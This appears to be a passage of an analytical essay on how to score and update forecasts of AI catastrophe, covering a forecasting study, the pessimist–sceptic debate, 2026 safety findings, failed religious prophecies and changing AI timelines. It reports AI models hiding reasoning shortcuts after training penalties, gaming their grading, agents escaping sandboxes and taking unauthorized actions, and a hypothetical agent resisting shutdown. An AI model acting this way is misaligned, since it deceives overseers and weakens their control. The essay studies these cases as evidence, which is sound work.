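where D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)). D is the improvement in log score that someone who now believes a expects from announcing a instead of her old figure b. In the researchers' example, Alice puts the risk at 20% and the chance of a yes at 35%, and would move to 28% after a yes or 15.7% after a no. With base-10 logarithms, the question is worth 0.0045 to her. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217, so the question gives her about 2% of what the oracle would. A question that good ranked near the top for the worried group.

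The table gives the group medians for the questions that ranked highest on either side, plus one about mathematics.

| Question, due by 2030 | Worried: chance of yes | Worried: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimate has halved | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are in a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
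| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the AI risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction to exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
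| AI swings a democratic election on its own initiative | 2% | 20% / 21% | 0.3% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| AI solves one of the great open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row do not always fit together.

The most informative question for each side was whether its own experts would change their minds. This is awkward because an expert's opinion is useful only if the expert is responding to other evidence, and the question leaves that evidence unspecified. Paul Christiano is one of the five named researchers, and his figures rose in the autumn of 2026, with no sign of a halving.

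The METR question is better because it concerns what AI systems can do. A yes answer would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, which implies a likelihood ratio of about ten. But the sceptics gave a yes only a 1% chance, and they couldn't consistently have thought such a large rise was likely. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently believe she has more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, because then her estimate should already be above 0.1%.

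The answer to the same question would hardly change the worried group's forecast, because its members disagreed about what a yes would mean. Some would worry more because the danger had come sooner, and others would worry less because the evaluators had caught it in time. The group's answers to a question about two AI disasters of growing size were odder. In ten-minute forecasts, the median risk if both disasters happened was 37%. In forecasts that took about an hour, it was 17%, below the 23% they gave if the disasters did not happen. Perhaps, on reflection, some of the group expected disasters to frighten governments into acting. The group's uncertainty about what such disasters would prove is a caution for critics and campaigners who plan to treat the first one as proof of their case.

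The researchers also measured how far the answer to each question would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a worried participant, and the METR question would narrow it most. The middle pair in that ranking were a sceptic at 0.2% and a worried participant at 22.9%. They would be about 30 points apart after a yes and about 19 after a no. Averaged over both outcomes, the question would close about one point of their gap, or 5%, mostly because the worried participant would lower their forecast after a no.

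The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most lives miserable. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Much of their disagreement is therefore about dates, which the capability record can help to settle, though the groups' answers to questions about capabilities barely changed their estimates of the risk.

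At least one question appears to have been answered. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", in *Understanding AI*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is both a Millennium Prize problem and one of Hilbert's, so it fits the question's wording, although a panel is the official judge. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the worried group 10%, for Brier scores of 0.64 and 0.81. Neither group thought it would matter much to the danger.

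Most of the other questions can stay open until 2030. The METR question needs a finding that AI has all three abilities, and an agent that breaks out of a test environment has shown at most part of one. The question's wording is also loose, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether "evade being deactivated" meant starting a new copy whenever one was shut down or the much harder task of breaking into other organisations' secured computers.

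### Can anything count against the argument?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) in response to critics who say the company will destroy the world. The essay attacks Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which argues that training will give AI systems strange preferences that nobody can predict, and that a superintelligence with such preferences would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues reply that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about superintelligence but none about earlier systems.

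Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome can be predicted even though the path and the date cannot. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against a strong program can't say which moves will beat her but can be sure of losing. This is a sound example of a predictable outcome, but the beginner's confidence rests on the many games in which strong programs have beaten beginners. There is no such record for superintelligence, so Yudkowsky and Soares rely on theory, chiefly a comparison with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but also gave them other desires, such as a taste for ice cream.

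Barnett and colleagues think the comparison between evolution and AI training fails. Evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every connection in an artificial network directly. They compare training to a child's upbringing, which shapes values fairly reliably. However, a superintelligence with ordinary human selfishness could be dangerous even without alien values.

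Defenders of the pessimists also reply that a theory can be tested only against a rival. They argue that pessimists predicted powerful general-purpose AI when many people thought it was centuries away, and that events have favoured the pessimists over those people. Events do not yet favour either the pessimists or the optimists who expected the same machines but think they will turn out safe. A reader commenting on a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay added that Yudkowsky had long ago objected to opponents who accept only one kind of evidence.

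The reply is right that testing a theory needs a rival, but wrong that the two must be equally hard to test. Suppose one theory gives a result a 95% chance and a vaguer one gives it 50%. If the result occurs, the likelihood ratio of the vague theory to the definite one is 0.53. If it doesn't, the ratio is 10. Evidence can therefore count against a vague theory, but only slowly and only when its rival makes a definite prediction.

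Both sides made a few predictions in advance. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easily companies could make them friendly. This account comes from their opponents, but if it is accurate, it is a real miss. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendliness proves little, because companies trained the models repeatedly until they sounded friendly. Yet they also list six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail and cheating on programming tasks, as the sort of thing their theory predicts. If that behaviour supports their theory, its absence would have counted against it. For example, if bad behaviour has a 90% chance under their theory and 60% under a rival, seeing it favours their theory by a factor of 1.5, and not seeing it would have favoured the rival by a factor of four. Their defence does work for a model's own statements that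 it is friendly, because both theories predict those statements.

Barnett and colleagues expect engineers to keep making AI safer by releasing it, watching for problems and fixing them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They also expect a stage when AI can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and think people will use that stage to correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that fixes tested on weak systems must work the first time on a system strong enough to kill everyone. Until such a system exists, both sides expect the fixes to work reasonably well. But Barnett and colleagues' view would be harder to defend if each new generation of models needed more fixes than the last, or if fixed problems came back in a form that was harder to detect. They don't say how much of this would change their minds, and they give no probability of extinction.

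### From hostile machines to extinction

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, disputes a later step. He does not think machines are trying to take over the world, at least for now, though he presumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually. Even if machines were hostile, superintelligent and impossible to unplug, he writes, somebody would still have to explain how this leads to the "complete annihilation of the human species". He says he has never seen a pessimist do this well, and that pessimists underrate humanity and know nothing about how war works. He thinks the attempt in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is the best so far but still unconvincing.

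This is a strong objection to a forecast that everyone will die. If a forecaster gives 60% each to superintelligence arriving within ten years, to its turning hostile and to people failing to stop it, the chance of all three is about 22%. To reach Hubinger's 10% for extinction, the forecaster must also give at least a 46% chance that such a system kills everybody. A reader who accepts Marcus's point would put that chance much lower. But the objection doesn't change the 22% chance of takeover, so it barely affects Christiano's or Lifland's forecasts.

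The sceptics in the 2023 study also argued that killing everyone is very hard, and worried participants listed this among the sceptics' best arguments. If this were the main disagreement, the two sides should nearly agree about disasters that leave survivors. But the worried group gave a 32% probability to AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the sceptics gave 1%, so their disagreement goes well beyond whether anyone would survive.

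Some developments would weaken Marcus's objection before any catastrophe occurred. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study gave two reasons to think extinction unlikely: highly deadly technology has never been cheap and easy to copy, and no supply chain has been automated enough to run without people. If either changed, hostile machines could cause extinction more easily. Deaths caused by AI would be weaker evidence against Marcus, because he expects them too and wants more regulation (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). An accident that killed thousands would fit his view as well as Hubinger's, unless investigators found that the system had intended the deaths.

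### What the findings of 2026 are worth

Several findings about model behaviour made news in 2026, and both camps cited them as evidence. The fairest way to judge whether a finding favours one camp is to ask how likely each should have thought it was before anyone reported it.

Google published two useful pieces of evidence in October, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, engineers accidentally penalized a model for writing about taking shortcuts in its reasoning. Shortcuts that it discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A pessimist would say that training taught the model to hide its behaviour. An optimist would say that the penalty applied to the writing, so the writing changed, and that Google noticed the mistake and learned from it. The finding fits both explanations, so it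 does little to favour either. It does make one kind of future evidence less valuable, since a model's clean written reasoning may only show what its trainers penalized.

The second finding was that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. This favours the optimists, but less so if the model could tell it was being tested, because pessimists would also have expected it to behave well then.

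AI agents also evaded containment in their sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies run them. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counts three major cases by early September. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British safety evaluation had found agents running on both companies' models taking unauthorized actions online. On September 30, the president of METR told a US Senate subcommittee about an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and about similar patterns across the industry (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Techdirt calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Jerry Kaplan, interviewed in Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, kept his view that the pessimists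 are mistaken.

The probabilities below are invented, and readers can put in their own. The last row is a hypothetical result.

| Result | Chance if the pessimists are right | Chance if the optimists are right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A penalty on written reasoning hides shortcuts | 80% | 75% | 1.07 |
| Argon does not sabotage monitoring in tests | 85% | 97% | 0.88 |
| Agents take unauthorized actions | 95% | 80% | 1.19 |
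| An agent resists shutdown, unprompted, after its task is over | 30% | 3% | 10 |

The first three ratios multiply to 1.11, so a year of alarming headlines would move an undecided reader only from 50% to 53% confidence in the pessimists.

The last row differs because an agent that breaks rules to finish its task may only be carrying out a request badly, which both sides expect. An agent that goes on protecting itself when it has no task left is much harder for the optimists to explain. If a year of careful searching found no such case, the ratio would be 0.70 / 0.97, or 0.72, in the optimists' favour. Investigators should therefore report what the agent was trying to do, whether anyone had told it to stop, and what it did next, because these details are more informative than the number of breakouts.

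### A forecast that others can mark

A forecaster can make this easier by publishing her early signs along with her forecast. The example below is invented, and it starts in 2028 so that all its early signs come before the period it covers.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | AI systems control the government of a G20 country for 90 days against the will of its officials, as judged by a panel named now |
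| Date | Between 1 January 2028 and 31 December 2029 |
| Probability | 10% |
| Condition | No law or agreement stops the training of the largest models for six months or more before 2030. Chance that one does: 25%. Probability of the event in that case: 4% |
| Early signs | The three below, checked on 31 December 2027 |

| Early sign | Chance of seeing it | Forecast if seen | Forecast if not seen |
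|---|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all the research at a leading AI company | 50% | 16% | 4% |
| An outside evaluator finds that a model can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown in realistic conditions | 25% | 22% | 6% |
| An agent outside any test keeps resisting an explicit order to stop | 10% | 28% | 8% |

The condition lets a scorer calculate her overall forecast as 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 4%, or 8.5%. The event needs a judge and a rule for borderline cases. The 2023 study counted a disaster as caused by AI only if more than 80% of a panel thought it would not have happened without AI developed after 2022. For the question about AI disasters, its organisers ruled that drones in Ukraine would not count, but that a terrorist's much deadlier bioweapon would if AI had made it possible.

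The revisions have to pass a simple check. If s is the chance of seeing the sign, then

forecast now = s × (forecast if seen) + (1 − s) × (forecast if not seen)

The second sign passes the check, since 0.25 × 22% + 0.75 × 6% = 10%. A forecaster who would raise her estimate to 30% if the sign appeared would have to lower it to 3.3% if it didn't. Anyone who would become more worried after bad news but no less worried without it fails the check, as does a sceptic who would become less worried after good news but no more worried without it.

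Each revision applies to one sign alone, so she can't simply add them up. AI that does nearly all the research at a leading company is also more likely to be able to copy itself, and a second sign adds less evidence if it usually comes with the first. The 2023 study has no data on what participants would believe if several cruxes came true together, so its table doesn't show how to combine the revisions. She would need to give a separate forecast for each combination she thinks likely.

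CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests also asking how strong the evidence is that a stated risk will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Two people can both say 10%, one after years of tests and the other because she has no idea. When an early sign appears, the second should be willing to revise her estimate much further than the first. Sceptics can also state in advance how much a sign would change their estimate. The median sceptic in the 2023 study in effect did this for METR's finding, putting the risk at 0.1% now and 1% if the finding comes, with a 1% chance that it will.

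## How groups responded when the date passed

A forecaster can publish, years ahead, how she will revise her forecast if the date passes without catastrophe, and still find reasons not to. The best-known evidence on how people respond to a failed prediction comes from a small group near Chicago who expected a flood in December 1954. For nearly seventy years, psychologists and scholars of religion cited the group as proof that people hold their beliefs more firmly after a prophecy fails, but archival research has since shown that much of the story was false.

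### Dorothy Martin's flood

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois, believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she predicted, based on these messages, that a flood would devastate North America on December 21 and that flying saucers would collect her followers the day before. Her main supporters were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's student health service, and his wife Lillian. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers, and published their observations in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956).

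Festinger, Riecken and Schachter expected the believers to become more committed after the failure. When events contradict a belief that someone has given up a great deal for, that person feels a discomfort that Festinger called cognitive dissonance. If other people still share the belief, the believer can ease the discomfort by keeping the belief and winning converts, since each convert makes it seem truer. The three researchers set five conditions for this response. The believer must be deeply convinced, have taken steps that are hard to undo, hold a belief specific enough for events to refute, see it refuted, and have the support of fellow believers.

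In their account, the group had shunned publicity and done little recruiting before the date. When no saucer came, Martin received a new message early on December 21 that God had called off the flood because her followers had spread so much light. The believers then phoned the newspapers they had been turning away and announced that they would sing carols outside the house on Christmas Eve. The psychologists suggested that the same process might explain why the early Christians preached so fervently after the crucifixion.

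Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared this account with Festinger's papers, including a newly unsealed box of the observers' notes. The group had been recruiting for months before the predicted flood. In April 1954 Martin wrote down messages telling her to spread the news and look for followers. *When Prophecy Fails* reports that apparently none of the fifty or more editors and publishers who received Laughead's first warning letter printed it, but the UFO magazine *Roundhouse* published it in September. Martin was also at odds with the local police over her work with high school students. On December 18, three days before the flood was due, Riecken wrote in his notes that press coverage had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

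The psychologists also described similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prediction to a man who had come to the door selling cemetery plots. The book treats this as part of the quiet phase. On December 18, after the saucers had failed to arrive at an earlier predicted time, an Air Force sergeant visited and heard an hour and a half of explanation. The book presents his visit as an example of the group's new zeal.

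Riecken was an observer who wanted to see a rationalization, and he helped to produce one on the night the theory depends on. Martin had told him that he was "the favorite son of the Most God", and the others treated him as a spiritual authority. When the saucers failed to appear, he pressed the members to admit that the prophecy had failed and mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation. She broke down in tears. Outside, he asked Laughead to help him with his doubts, and Laughead described everything he had sacrificed and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

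The group's faith did not seem to grow afterward either. A paid observer who visited on Christmas Day found no recruiting. In 1955 Martin told the editor of another UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and within two years she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. The group dissolved. She later gathered new students under the name Sister Thedra, and they published twenty-four volumes of her teachings, which contain no defense of the flood prophecy or the message that cancelled it.

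Festinger's figures also changed. The 1956 book reports 33 people at the meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, eight of them heavily committed. A year later he described a group of 25 to 30 people who believed completely. Kelly concludes that the misrepresentations were deliberate.

### Did Martin give up her belief?

Not everyone accepts that Martin recanted. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* points out that she never plainly admitted an error. Like Laughead, who thought that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", she reinterpreted the promised rescue as spiritual rather than physical. The historian Aaron Gulyas told the site that Kelly had focused too narrowly on recruiting and should have paid more attention to how the believers' commitment to UFOs deepened after the prediction failed.

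Kelly's case against the book is the stronger one, because the book made claims about this prophecy and about recruiting. He adds that Festinger's team argued only that disappointed Christians should have abandoned their sect, not Christianity, so a lasting belief in flying saucers shouldn't count as faith in the flood. Gulyas's point is more useful for judging forecasters, though. Martin gave up the flood prediction but went on trusting the messages it came from. A source that wrongly predicts a flood deserves less trust about everything else, but she seems to have trusted the messages less only about dates.

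The main defence of Festinger's theory, *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), does not mention Kelly. The psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones co-wrote it in answer to a New Yorker article that had used the 1956 study, among other evidence, to question whether cognitive dissonance exists. She and her co-author reply that thousands of later experiments support the theory, and that Festinger never said believers would always become more committed or stay that way for ever. In one experiment, Christians who accepted as genuine an article denying that Jesus was the son of God then believed more strongly in his divinity. A large replication in 2024 gave mixed results. People who wrote an essay against their own views shifted towards the essay's position, as the theory predicts, but giving them more choice about writing it made no difference. Defenders say that even the group with little choice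 felt fairly free.

People do sometimes cling harder to a belief when evidence goes against it. But an afternoon's experiment is weak evidence of what a group does in the months after a public failure, and the most famous case study of such a group has been discredited. Festinger and his colleagues blamed the group's break-up on the police and the courts, since Martin fled the Chicago area under threat of commitment to a mental hospital. Legal pressure can't explain why she never taught the prophecy to the new followers she found later.

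The theory also fits AI forecasters less well than critics who apply it tend to assume. It covers only beliefs that events can refute, and a year without a catastrophe cannot refute a forecast that put the chance at 10%. Someone who made that forecast and keeps most of her belief afterwards has updated correctly, so no psychological explanation is needed.

### Counting the groups that vanished

Two influential reviews had generalized from such cases. In 1985 J. Gordon Melton wrote that "within religious groups, prophecy seldom fails", because any one prediction is a small part of the beliefs a religion rests on. In 1999 Lorne Dawson concluded that many groups survive a failed prophecy, though he had doubts about relying on Martin's group.

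Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that this conclusion comes from survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. Suppose 100 groups announce a date for the end of the world and 30 of them still exist ten years later. A scholar who finds all 30, but only 7 of the 70 that broke up, has 37 cases, 81% of which survived.

Kelly also rechecked the cases that Melton and Dawson had reviewed. Of Melton's five examples of survival, two groups had fallen apart at once, one had lost a large share of its members, and nobody can verify what happened to another. Melton and Dawson both counted Martin's group as a survivor. Dawson also listed the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, a Canadian group, as a survivor, though his own source had already reported its demise. Kelly finds that, across the published case studies, the most common outcome is that the group ends.

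Kelly's cases undermine the claim that failed prophecies make groups stronger, but they don't quite show that failure causes groups to collapse, because small fringe groups often fold anyway. Local flying saucer clubs in the 1950s came and went quickly, some within a few months, without any failed prophecy. To measure the effect of failure, a researcher would have to compare groups whose prophecies failed with similar groups that had set no date, and Kelly's cases don't allow that.

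Most studies of single groups have found similar results. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden looked for the effect in a group of Pentecostals whose apocalypse had not come. The members kept their faith but did not try to win converts, although Festinger's team would have predicted that they would. A breakaway Baha'i group in the United States, led by Leland Jensen, lost members, conviction and enthusiasm after a disaster he had predicted for 1980 did not happen. By 1995 Jensen had set twenty dates for Armageddon or for lesser disasters leading up to it. The followers most troubled by the first failure had presumably left, so those who stayed were easier to satisfy.

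Jehovah's Witnesses are the clearest example of a group that lasted. They looked to 1914, then 1925, then 1975, and they have millions of members today. Yet two studies, one of them about 1975 and the Dutch Witnesses, found that failed dates reduced their recruiting, the reverse of what Festinger's team predicted. Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, objects to calling the prophecies failures, arguing that neither the Watch Tower Society, which directs the Witnesses, nor biblical scholars understand prophecy as a prediction that can fail. The Society has changed its calculations several times, including a new chronology in 1935. Witnesses now teach that Christ began to rule invisibly in heaven in 1914.

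Chryssides may well be right about how believers understand the word. But a statement can't be scored if no event could contradict it, and the 1914 prediction became impossible to contradict only after the year had passed.

Kelly notices that groups that take their date from a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, are more likely to survive a failed prophecy than groups that rely on one person's revelations. Arithmetic shows why. Suppose a believer is 99% sure that the Bible foretells the date and 70% sure that her leader has worked it out correctly, so that she gives the prophecy a 69% chance. When it fails, at least one of these beliefs must be wrong, and the leader's calculation is the more likely error. She should now be about 97% sure of the Bible and 2% sure of the calculation. If she is instead 70% sure of a medium's messages and 99% sure that the medium wrote them down correctly,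 the same failure should cut her trust in the messages from 70% to 2%.

People who expect an AI catastrophe are in a similar position, because their forecast combines an argument about danger with an estimate of when dangerous systems will arrive. If they were much surer of the danger than of the date, a missed date should mostly reduce their confidence in the timing. This reasoning is sound, but repeated misses should eventually weaken the stronger belief too. If the leader keeps producing new calculations and the believer gives each a 70% chance, her confidence that a date has been foretold should fall from 99% to 97% after one failure, 90% after two, 73% after three and 44% after four.

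### The defences of political experts

Most religious prophets make few predictions, but Philip Tetlock studied people who make them for a living. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers forecasts by 284 professional commentators and advisers on politics and economics. Besides scoring the forecasts, he asked some of the experts in advance how likely an outcome would be if their own view of the world was right, and how likely if a rival view was. Once the outcome was known, he asked how confident they still were in their own view.

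In an invented case, an expert who is 70% confident in her own theory says that a government will fall with a probability of 20% under that theory and 60% under the rival one. The government falls. By her own figures, her confidence should drop to

0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 44%

If she tells Tetlock that she is now 65% confident, she has made about a fifth of the change that her earlier estimates called for. The experts he studied readily raised their confidence when their own theory did well, but lowered it much less than they had promised when it did badly. The worst were those he called hedgehogs, who explain everything by one big idea, and some of them became more confident after their predictions failed. Foxes, who draw on many ideas, came closer to revising their views as much as they had promised.

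Tetlock catalogued seven ways experts explained their failed predictions. The AI examples are invented, and some could apply to a sceptic as well as a pessimist.

| Defence | How an AI forecaster might use it | What would make it fair |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions did not hold | "The companies slowed down" | She stated the condition beforehand |
| An outside shock intervened | "A war cut off the supply of chips" | Her probability had allowed for shocks |
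| I was almost right | "An agent nearly escaped" | Her rivals had said that even a near miss was unlikely |
| Only the timing was off | "It will be 2030 instead" | Her original forecast, updated, gives the new date |
| Nobody can predict such things | "AI progress is chaotic" | She said so before, and gave cautious figures |
| I made the right mistake | "Better to warn too often than too seldom" | She is defending the warning and not the probability |
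| Unlikely things happen | "I said 4%, and 4% chances come up" | They come up about 4% of the time across her forecasts |

Experts whose forecasts had failed endorsed these defences far more than experts whose forecasts had come true, though a successful forecaster could just as reasonably have said that she was almost wrong. Tetlock accepted that any of the seven defences might be true in a given case. When he gave partial credit for near misses and bad timing, the gap between the hedgehogs' and the foxes' scores narrowed but did not close.

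Paul Ehrlich's remark that timing is different for an ecologist belongs in the fourth row. He never gave a forecast that could be updated to a later date.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has left a more complete record of its forecast changes than any other group that worries about AI. In November 2025, seven months after publishing *AI 2027*, it noted that the medians behind the scenario were later than the title year. In January 2026, its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected stories in the Guardian, the Independent and other papers. Several had compared the old mode, 2027, with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028 when the scenario came out, so the move to December 2030 was about two and a half years rather than nearly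 four.

The project tracks several milestones, which a reader has to keep apart:

- an *Automated Coder* is good enough that a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software;
- a *Superhuman AI Researcher* would make the company's human researchers dispensable in the same way;
- AGI, in the project's usage, means AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

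| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 | Likely during 2027 |

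Forecasters first moved their dates later. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 from late 2022 until February 2025, when he moved it to 2028 because of an argument by Lifland and a colleague about the gap between benchmark scores and real work. He added that slowing gains from larger training runs had probably made him more ready to accept it. In August he moved to the end of 2029 after talking to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had earlier written that very fast progress in 2025 might mean AI succeeding at eight-hour tasks half the time by about August. That hadn't happened, because the length of task that AI could manage was doubling every 135 days, compared with 210 historically, which was still too slow for his fast case.

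Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the group's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. A new model in December put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the estimate was later in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

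In April 2026 the dates moved earlier again, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, listed their reasons under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" METR had published a better version of its test. New models had kept up the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete at an 80% success rate, from three years of a person's work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

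That last change, from three years to one, has weaker support than the others because it is based on an impression, which is harder for outsiders to check than a trend. It saves about 1.6 doublings, which at his new rate is roughly six months of the total shift of about a year and a half.

By August all three authors had moved their dates slightly earlier, assuming companies go as fast as they technically can. Their ranges differed much more than their medians. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070. If 2030 ends without one and nobody has slowed down, that will count heavily against Kokotajlo's forecast but hardly at all against Lifland's.

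The largest surprise came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive from their model, had put the chance of a figure that high by November below 4%. The new evidence contradicted the assumption that had pushed their dates back in December 2025, which was that AI would add little to the speed of research until it could do all the coding.

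If METR is right, the model's forecast was badly wrong. It gave what happened a probability of 4%, for a log score of 3.2, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip (lower is better). But METR's figure is uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If AI accounts for the same share throughout that range, its own contribution could be a factor of anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4. At the low end, the model's error would be small.

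The group said outright that its model had been wrong. It looked for the cause but reported that it could not reach strong conclusions. As part of its response, it kept the old model and discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimates. Matching the November estimate alone gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. A weakness of this method is that it relies on rare runs of a model that has just failed. The group also used simple methods. Extending the recent trend in the quality of AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and the others gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

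Such a miss should shift trust between models quickly. In an invented example, a forecaster is 75% confident in a slow model, under which the November figure had a 4% chance, and 25% confident in a fast model, under which it had a 30% chance. After METR's report, her confidence in the slow model should drop to 29%. Lifland revised his forecast at least as sharply. In August, his median date for the Automated Coder, the easier milestone, was January 2030. In November, he expected the harder milestone in 2027.

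### The worried scientists of 2025

Before these dates moved earlier, people who wanted faster AI development had declared the warnings a failure. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after much advance praise, and many users found it disappointing. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong".

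For a story in MIT Technology Review, a journalist then asked 20 people who study AI safety or campaign for it whether they had changed their minds. Most said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year earlier, but this had not made them less worried about what would happen when such systems arrived. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reprints the story's opening.

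Sacks and Krishnan were scoring a forecast that hardly anyone discussed here had made. In November 2025 Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2030, and none of the years he or Lifland had named had passed. One disappointing product was some evidence against the fastest forecasts of progress, as Greenblatt had already acknowledged, but almost none about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. A year later, METR reports that the pace at one leading company has doubled, so "proven" looks far too strong even as a claim about speed.

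Among the campaigners, Stuart Russell, who wrote a textbook-length case for controlling AI, said that the argument "isn't about imminence". That is true of his own argument but less true of people who name a decade, as Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic. A movement can't use short dates to attract attention and then disown them when they look doubtful.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, gave a better reason for standing firm. She said that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, it would still be a huge deal and many people should be working on it. So her advice doesn't depend on whether the date is 2028 or 2035. Someone who moves their date by two years and keeps the same policy may be reasoning well, provided that some date would change the policy. For Toner, that date may be roughly 30 years away.

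The interviews can't show how often the events of 2025 changed people's minds. The journalist chose people who now study AI safety or campaign for it, and someone who stopped worrying because of the slow year might have left the field and so not been interviewed. Kelly found the same bias in the studies of religious groups.

### Naming the error, moving both ways

The groups can be compared on what they did once they had been wrong.

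| Group | Did they say what had gone wrong? | Which way did they move? | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and the Laugheads | Only by denying they had meant it literally | They dropped the flood | The event, but not their trust in its source |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | They redid the calculation | Later each time | The date, or what the date had meant |
| Tetlock's losing experts | Seldom | Barely | Their explanation, more than their theory |
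| AI Futures Project | Yes, with reasons | Later in 2025, earlier in 2026 | The probabilities attached to each milestone |
| Safety advocates, late 2025 | They said that dangerous systems were further off | Slightly later | The date, but not the danger |

Only the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts both earlier and later and explained each change. Lifland's explanations included errors that embarrassed him. In July 2022, for example, he admitted that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two tests, and his median forecast for AGI then moved from 2060 to 2050. The project also has advantages that the others lacked. It gets new benchmark results every few months, while Martin had one date, and its readers reward it for publishing corrections.

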